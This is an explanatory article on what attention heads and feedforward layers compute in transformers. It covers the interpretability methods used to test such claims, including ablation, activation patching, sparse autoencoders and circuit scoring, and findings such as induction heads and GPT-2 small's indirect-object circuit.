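# What attention and feedforward layers do inside a transformer: the interpretability evidence

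## What do attention and feedforward sublayers compute, and what does that leave unexplained?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, and almost all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first one, for machine translation. A transformer consists mainly of a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer lets each position in the text use information from other positions. The feedforward sublayer, often called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the information at each position separately. Training on text sets the numbers, or weights, in both sublayers, so the designers choose the form of the computation but not what any particular part ends up doing.

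Transformers are often summarized by saying that attention moves information and feedforward layers store knowledge. Moving information is close to what attention is designed to do, but whether feedforward layers store knowledge depends on what training produces, so only experiments on trained models can support that claim. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability run such experiments to break a trained network down into steps that a person can follow.

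### From tokens to predictions

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers, and the widest models use tens of thousands.

The embedding starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every sublayer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions. With x for the stream as it enters the layer:

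x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + Feedforward(x_mid)

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

These equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the stream before or after each sublayer, and the way models represent word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each embedding, whereas most current models rotate vectors inside the attention sublayer by an amount that depends on position. Some models also run both sublayers in parallel on the same input, including the Pythia models, which are common in interpretability research (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature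 Circuits*).

Every sublayer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the sublayers' outputs. A researcher can therefore ask how much each term contributed to a given logit. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this property. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets a later sublayer read what a much earlier one wrote. The channel is also crowded, because a feedforward sublayer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 hidden units per dimension have already written to the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some hidden units and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

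There is no reason to expect an individual coordinate of the residual stream, such as coordinate 217, to be meaningful. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### One attention head

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The original model had eight per sublayer, each 64 dimensions wide. A head has four learned matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). With residual vectors as rows, the head computes three vectors at every position:

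qᵢ = xᵢQ,  kᵢ = xᵢK,  vᵢ = xᵢV

To find how strongly position i attends to position j, it takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides by the square root of the head's width m:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m

A softmax over all the positions j turns these scores into weights αᵢⱼ that are positive and add up to 1. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the values with those weights, and the output matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream:

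outputᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) O

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what a position offers and the value as the content itself. This description makes the formulas easier to remember, but nothing forces the learned parameters to fit it. The scores are divided by √m because dot products of wide vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a range where learning signals nearly vanish during training. A model that generates text from left to right also needs a mask, which sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity so that their weights become zero.

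Vaswani and colleagues described the attention sublayer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products. Heads in the same sublayer therefore work independently, and a head's output can affect only heads in later layers.

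They also regrouped the four matrices into two. Substituting the definitions of q, k and v gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ (QKᵀ) xⱼᵀ / √m

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ (VO)

An attention head's query and key matrices matter only through their product QKᵀ, called the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. Its value and output matrices matter only through their product VO, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Researchers can study the two circuits separately.

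### A head worked by hand

Suppose the residual stream and the attention head are both two numbers wide, and three tokens have residual vectors x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1). Q leaves a vector unchanged, K doubles the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, V swaps the coordinates, and O doubles the first coordinate. The query at the third position is (1, 1), and the calculation is as follows.

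| Position read | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.620 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.707 | 0.493 | 0.074 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.306 | (1, 1) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.380, 0.926). The output matrix maps this to (0.760, 0.926), and adding the result to the stream changes the third position from (1, 1) to (1.760, 1.926).

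The two circuits lead to the same answer more directly. Here QKᵀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, −1), so two positions that share a large first coordinate attend to each other, while a shared second coordinate reduces that attention. VO has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), so it writes the source's first coordinate into the destination's second coordinate.

Doubling the first token's vector x₁ to (2, 0) changes its key as well as its value, so its attention weight rises to 0.870 and the output becomes (0.259, 1.845). If the weights had stayed fixed, position 1's contribution would have doubled from (0, 0.620) to (0, 1.240), and the output would have been (0.760, 1.546). The head is linear along the path through the values but strongly nonlinear along the path through the attention pattern.

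### The feedforward sublayer

The original feedforward sublayer takes the stream vector x at one position, widens it, sets negative entries to zero and narrows it again:

Feedforward(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, the hidden stage was 2,048 wide, four times the width of the stream. Each layer has its own weights and applies the same ones at every position. The formula can be split by hidden unit, or neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of x with its column of W₁, which is the direction it responds to, then adds a bias and sets negative results to zero to get its activation. It then multiplies its row of W₂, which is the direction it writes, by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

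The toy head above shows how the two sublayers connect. A neuron with input weights (−1, 1) and no bias has an activation of 0 on the third token's original vector, (1, 1). After the head acts, the vector is (1.760, 1.926) and the activation is 0.166, so the neuron now contributes to the feedforward sublayer's output. The neuron takes input only from the third position, but it responds to information the head moved there from elsewhere in the sequence.

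Most current models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several forms. The one that caught on is SwiGLU:

Feedforward(x) = (Swish(xG) ⊗ xW₁)W₂

G is a third learned matrix, ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(z) is z times a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. To keep the number of weights equal, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. After 524,288 training steps, the gated model had a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for the plain version (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and says the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood. Gating makes neurons somewhat harder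 to interpret, because a neuron's activation is now the product of two values read from the residual stream and can be strongly negative as well as positive.

Many recent models replace the single feedforward sublayer with a mixture of experts, a set of feedforward networks from which a small router picks a few for each token. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 of 64 experts per token.

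### What the design guarantees

Only attention carries information from one position to another, whether the weights are trained or random. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, just an embedding and an unembedding. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Adding any number of feedforward sublayers without attention would not let it use earlier tokens.

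The feedforward sublayer takes one position at a time as input, but the vector at that position may already hold information from the whole preceding text.

A head's output is linear in the values once its attention pattern is fixed. As a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention sublayers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so one can multiply the matrices together to see what each path through the model contributes. This doesn't work for a model with feedforward sublayers, because their activation functions stay nonlinear even when the attention patterns are frozen.

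These statements still hold for newer designs, but they need broadening. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and finds them surprisingly alike in structure, but other models differ more. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with three linear-attention layers for every standard attention layer. Linear attention omits the usual softmax and takes less compute. In such a model, the statement about positions has to cover both kinds of attention. The *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026), a running record of open-weight models, also includes designs that replace the residual stream's simple running sum, such as the hyper-connections in DeepSeek V4, and one design with a separate memory module. Results from GPT-2 do not automatically carry over to these designs.

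### What the design leaves open

Every attention head in a model uses the same formula. Heads differ only in a few matrices of trained numbers, so the formula can't be used to tell what each head does. Vaswani and colleagues already noted that heads seemed to learn different tasks, some related to syntax, but they based this on looking at attention patterns for example sentences.

Explaining why a head attends where it does is even harder. The QK circuit of a head in the twentieth layer acts on vectors that the previous nineteen layers have modified, so its matrix alone does not explain the head's attention pattern. For example, the induction head, Elhage and colleagues' best-known finding, continues a repeated sequence. It can locate its target only because a head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head's attention pattern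 alone does not show this earlier step.

The 2021 framework doesn't explain what feedforward sublayers add. It left them out because their neurons had proved so hard to interpret, but they hold two thirds of the weights in a standard layer. If the residual stream is d wide, the four attention matrices, taken over all heads, have 4d² weights, and the two feedforward matrices, with a hidden layer 4d wide, have 8d². Elhage and colleagues called the omission a major weakness of their work. They thought that even less than the remaining third of a model could be understood without the feedforward sublayers, because so many attention heads interact with them.

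Nothing in the design limits each part to one function. Training optimizes the whole model for good predictions and has no term for keeping functions separate. The formulas also do not explain why depth matters. Stacking layers lets an earlier head's output change the queries, keys or values of a later one, and the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. Researchers have to study a trained model to find out which of these combinations it uses.

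The transformer's equations allow information to move between positions only through attention, but they don't guarantee that a given head moves much. A head may attend to its own position, or to a token whose value vector is close to zero, and then it moves almost nothing between positions.

The equations allow feedforward sublayers to store knowledge but do not imply that they do. One influential reading treats each neuron as an entry in a key-value memory, but other weights can hold knowledge too. Elhage and colleagues found examples in small attention-only models, which have no feedforward sublayers. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one head's weights raise the probability of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The researchers also observe that the direct path from embedding to unembedding often represents pairs such as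 "Barack" followed by "Obama". These examples show only that other weights can store such facts, and a model with feedforward sublayers might store the same facts there instead.

*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Xu and colleagues that supports the division of labour. In their one-layer transformer, attention selects and extracts information while the MLP retains knowledge. For deep models, the evidence is experimental and varies in strength.

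### Features and the tools for finding them

Researchers usually describe what a part of a model does in terms of features. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the model represents, but the term has been hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which seemed too broad, or as a property that people can understand, which would exclude anything a model discovers that people have not. They tentatively settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

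Most researchers also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, so that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which one direction responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When researchers fixed that direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This intervention showed that the direction affects the output, which the correlation alone could not show.

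Many neurons do not stand for a single feature, which makes them harder to interpret. A neuron or head is polysemantic if it serves several unrelated functions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting their directions overlap. The 2022 toy experiments showed how this can arise in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.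 Overlap causes interference, since an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have room for many overlapping features.

It is less certain how far this extends to real models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points to evidence of superposition in the early layers of one language model. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, because they can lower a model's loss even without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model must guess among three tokens in the other three, for an average loss of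 ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

To separate such mixtures, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and total feature activation, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a sublayer of 512 neurons, and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used automatic scoring and found the same on average.

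A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation vector contains, but not how the model computed it. For the second question Dunefsky and colleagues used a transcoder, a wide and sparse network that receives the feedforward sublayer's input and learns to imitate its output. The two tools can share the same architecture:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

Transcoder(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder learns to reproduce the output the sublayer would have produced from that input. The direct link between a feature in one transcoder and a feature in a later one is then the earlier feature's activation on the particular text multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. In a blind comparison on one layer of a Pythia model, researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder,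 which is too small a difference to favour either. Because a transcoder is a substitute for the sublayer, findings from it apply to the original only as far as the two agree. Recent transcoders are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) fits one to each layer, with 163,840 features in each. A cross-layer variant also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later feedforward sublayers.

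## How is a function assigned to one part of a model?

Most of the evidence about what a particular head or neuron does comes from four methods. From weakest to strongest, these are reading a head's attention weights, reading which next tokens a part's output makes more likely, removing the part (ablation), and replacing its output with one from a different input (activation patching). The first two only observe the model, while the last two change part of its computation and measure the effect.

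### Attention weights

Attention weights show where a head reads, but not what it copies or whether any later part uses it.

Two 2019 papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then searched for very different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights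 highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", and the output was essentially the same. The main exception was a medical task, where altering the weights did change the prediction when the model judged that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detached the weights from the network that computes them and treated every text separately. They first tested the same kind of network with all weights fixed to be equal. On a news task, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and the task could not show whether attention explains predictions. Next they trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, though the weights differed less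 from the originals than those from Jain and Wallace's search did. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that saw every word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights from the trained models. The adversarial weights did as well as the originals on only one of four datasets.

The learned weights had therefore captured real information about which words matter, even though other weights could support the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Neither paper tested a transformer, but one problem that Jain and Wallace suspected also applies to transformers. Their network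 mixed information from the whole text into each position before applying attention, so a weight on the position of "waste" was not a weight on that word alone. The same is true of every transformer layer after the first.

Some researchers responded by correcting attention maps for the size of the vectors that a head moves, as *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts. For this reason, the *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) displays a map of each token's contribution beside the attention map. Others turned to intervention, a shift traced in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026). It gives the example of Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time and found that most contributed little. Attention maps can still suggest what a head might do.

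### Outputs as votes

The final residual vector is a sum of outputs, so a researcher can pass any one output through the unembedding and see which tokens it favours. This is direct logit attribution. If o is the part's output, uₜ is the unembedding vector for token t (including any learned scaling) and σ is the final normalisation factor from that run, then

vote for t = (o · uₜ) / σ

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. It gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used it on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. In the four smallest of six Pythia models, the correct name's lead over the other name rose above its final value in the middle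 layers and then fell, while in the two largest the lead was greatest at the output.

A part's vote measures only its direct effect on the output. A head that only prepares information for later heads may have almost no vote. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model had almost no direct effect, yet removing them changed the output a lot.

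Later layers can also cancel a vote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions). GPT-2, which much interpretability work studies, did not show this pattern, so votes may be a better guide there than in newer models.

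### Ablation

Ablation measures the total effect of a part, including everything later parts do with its output. If the correct token's logit drops, the model was relying on that part for this input, but the drop alone does not show what the part contributed. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that completing "The Colosseum is in" requires the model to register that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark and that it asks for a location. Ablating a part that helps with any of these could lower the logit for "Rome".

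The result also depends on what replaces the missing output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on some other text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats these as different doses of the same intervention. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. The midpoint, 2, doesn't indicate which statement is true. On a scale where the true value is +1, the midpoint is 0 and the false value is −1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which is well past "false". If the dataset average is 2, mean ablation removes the signal, so the two methods can give quite different results.

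Zero ablation can make a helpful head look harmful. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zeroed the output of a last-layer head in a small Pythia model. Attention and feedforward layers run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation comes between that head's output and the unembedding. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct contribution to that logit had been positive. Removing an output tends to shorten the residual vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies the contributions that remain.

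### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a part's output on one prompt with its output on another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt. The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run, replacing one activation with the saved activation from the same part of the model. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information about the landmark. Because the prompts share their language and grammar, patching parts that handle only those should have no effect.

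A patch tests different things depending on its direction. Denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, copies an activation from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt, which tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the normal one, which tests whether the part is necessary. If the behaviour needs both head A and head B, restoring one alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, while corrupting one has no effect. A patch that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the information lies elsewhere.

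A related method, path patching, sends the changed activation to only one later part of the model. This can show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

Patching one part at a time leaves a further gap, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) describe in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose head A feeds head B, and B's output b normally follows A's output a along a line, b = ma + c. Patching A moves both values along that line, and patching B leaves a at its normal value a₀. The product

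(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in every such run. An account of the two heads that includes this interaction fits the data exactly as well as one without it, yet the accounts make different predictions when both heads change. Real models are less tidy, and single patches never missed the interaction completely in 185 runs on three models. But in 171 of them, patching both parts together made it more than ten times as visible.

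Kadu and colleagues also tested directly whether one head's effect stays the same when an earlier head is changed. For two connected heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They consider this result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads is unresolved.

### Scoring a circuit

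When several parts together seem to account for a behaviour, researchers can test the whole set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out two standard scores. They choose a measure m of the behaviour, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" after "The parents". Writing M for the full model, C for the circuit, C̄ for everything outside it and ∅ for a model with every part mean-ablated, the scores are

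Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Each m is an average over a set of prompts. The researcher measures m(C) by keeping the circuit and ablating the rest of the model, and m(C̄) by doing the reverse. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness, despite the name, is 0, because the behaviour should disappear when the circuit is ablated.

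Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.4, and ablating everything reduces it to 0.4. A researcher proposes a circuit of heads A and B, then adds head C.

| Circuit | m, circuit kept | Faithfulness | m, circuit ablated | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 4.2 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Without A and B, the model still shows 60% of the behaviour, because C can perform much of the same function. Measuring only faithfulness would make A and B look like nearly the whole explanation.

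### When other parts compensate

Real models contain heads like head C. Rushing and Nanda measure this kind of self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention sublayers of a Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts and found that later sublayers compensated for part of the loss. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. They called this the hydra effect, because a later attention sublayer often contributed more once an earlier one was removed. Late feedforward sublayers also compensated, because they normally suppressed the most likely token and did so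 less after the ablation. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda extended the result to single heads on ordinary text. Repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. They estimated that normalisation alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the measure approximate. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements in four larger models and attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, so its share seems to depend heavily on the setting.

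Even the most important heads can seem unimportant when removed, because other heads compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally supply the right name in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. The right name's margin over the wrong one, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all eleven heads' individual effects. To find such backups, they compared how much each head mattered before and after removing the main three. Their ranking separated backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

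Larger models may compensate less for ablated heads. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablating enough name-retrieving heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model compensated for the entire loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still about 0.38 logits short. If this holds for other tasks, ablation understates a head's role less in large models than in the small ones researchers studied first.

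Researchers disagree about whether the compensating parts really switch on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most were already counteracting the ablated part in the intact model, and that removing it only leaves their effect unopposed. In their experiments, the contribution of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those 68 had already been counteracting the ablated part. Gupta and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 XL fit this account only partly. After they removed ten heads, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from heads known to suppress the answer and 0.51 from all other heads and feedforward sublayers. Some of the components behind that larger share could also have been counteracting the removed heads already, so these figures do not settle the question.

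The label "backup" describes what some attention heads do on one family of prompts. On more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw these heads move names while the main heads were intact, so the backup heads may have a regular function there.

### Tests for a claimed function

Suppose a researcher claims that a head copies a name from earlier in a sentence to its end. The claim should pass several tests:

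- The head attends to the name wherever it appears, and its OV circuit turns that name's vector into a vote for the same name.
- Patching in the head's output from a prompt with a different name moves the prediction towards that name, while changing only the setting or the word order does not.
- The effect shows up under both mean and resample ablation, and the researcher has repeated the test with likely backups removed.
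- The head's effect stays about the same when an earlier head in the circuit changes too.
- A circuit that includes the head scores well on both faithfulness and completeness, and scores worse without it.
- On ordinary text, the head is copying names in most of the places where it has a large effect. If it often does something else, the claim holds only for the prompts tested.

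## Which functions have been found for attention heads?

Researchers have found heads that continue repeated sequences, copy names, retrieve details from long documents, and lower the probability of words that the model would otherwise repeat. They have tested most of these functions on narrow tasks, and the most detailed accounts come from small models. Many other heads put most of their attention on the first token and add almost nothing on most text.

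### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. If each word is one token, the likely next token after "Dora Vale laughed and Dora" is "Vale", even if the name never occurred in the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that small attention-only models make this prediction with two heads in different layers.

A previous-token head acts first. At every position it attends to the position just before and adds that token's identity to the residual stream.

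| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches "Dora"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dora | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | Vale | Dora | yes |
| 3 | laughed | Vale | no |
| 4 | and | laughed | no |
| 5 | Dora | and | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at position 5 carries the current token, "Dora", and its keys carry the information in the third column. Only the key at position 2 matches, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the logit for "Vale".

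One attention layer is not enough for this. In the first layer, the key at position 2 depends only on "Vale" and its position, so a head would give it the same score whether the text began "Dora Vale" or "Anna Vale". A second head in the same layer doesn't help, because heads in one layer work independently. With a previous-token head A in an earlier layer, the stream at position 2 becomes roughly x₂ + x₁V_AO_A, and the induction head's score for that position is

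s₅₂ ≈ (x₅QKᵀx₂ᵀ + x₅QKᵀ(V_AO_A)ᵀx₁ᵀ) / √m

The first term compares "Dora" with "Vale", and the second compares "Dora" with the earlier "Dora". If the matrices in the second term give high scores to identical tokens, the head can find its target for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the heads work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help.

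Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the two-layer requirement for induction heads by changing the architecture. They let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, in a learned proportion. This gives a single layer the shifted keys that normally require a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change improved sharply at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and deeper models improved earlier in training than usual.

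### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, the drop grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same stretch.

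The timing could have another cause. Models may learn to combine layers at that point, which would help many mechanisms at once. Ablation is stronger evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning disappeared. They did not ablate heads in their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt give the model ten example pairs, such as words and their opposites, but shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correctly paired examples. If this raises the model's probability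 of giving the right answer, the head carries information about the task.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads overlapped little, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap at all. However, function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, so removing induction heads would also remove some heads that carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt accuracy on example-based tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly.

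The two studies measure different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss drops over a long text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Induction heads are also essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Induction heads therefore do much of the copying of repeated patterns, but learning a task from examples depends more on other heads, at least in larger models.

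### A circuit for choosing a name

The indirect-object task shows how several kinds of head work together. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, does this. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

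The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. Their account has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads arrive at the same information by a different route, with help from previous-token heads.
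2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on what the earlier heads recorded there. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads, also acting at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues altered each separately and found that position had the larger effect. The induction heads in this circuit therefore help mark a name the model should avoid, whereas induction heads normally promote the token they attend to.

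To test the last step, the researchers ran the vectors of many names through the name movers' OV circuits. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of those names. The circuit also includes the eight backup heads described earlier.

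The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With everything else mean-ablated, it produced 87% of the model's logit difference. It did worse on a completeness test, in which the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether their logit differences still matched. They matched when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found cases where they differed by up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the model must have other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

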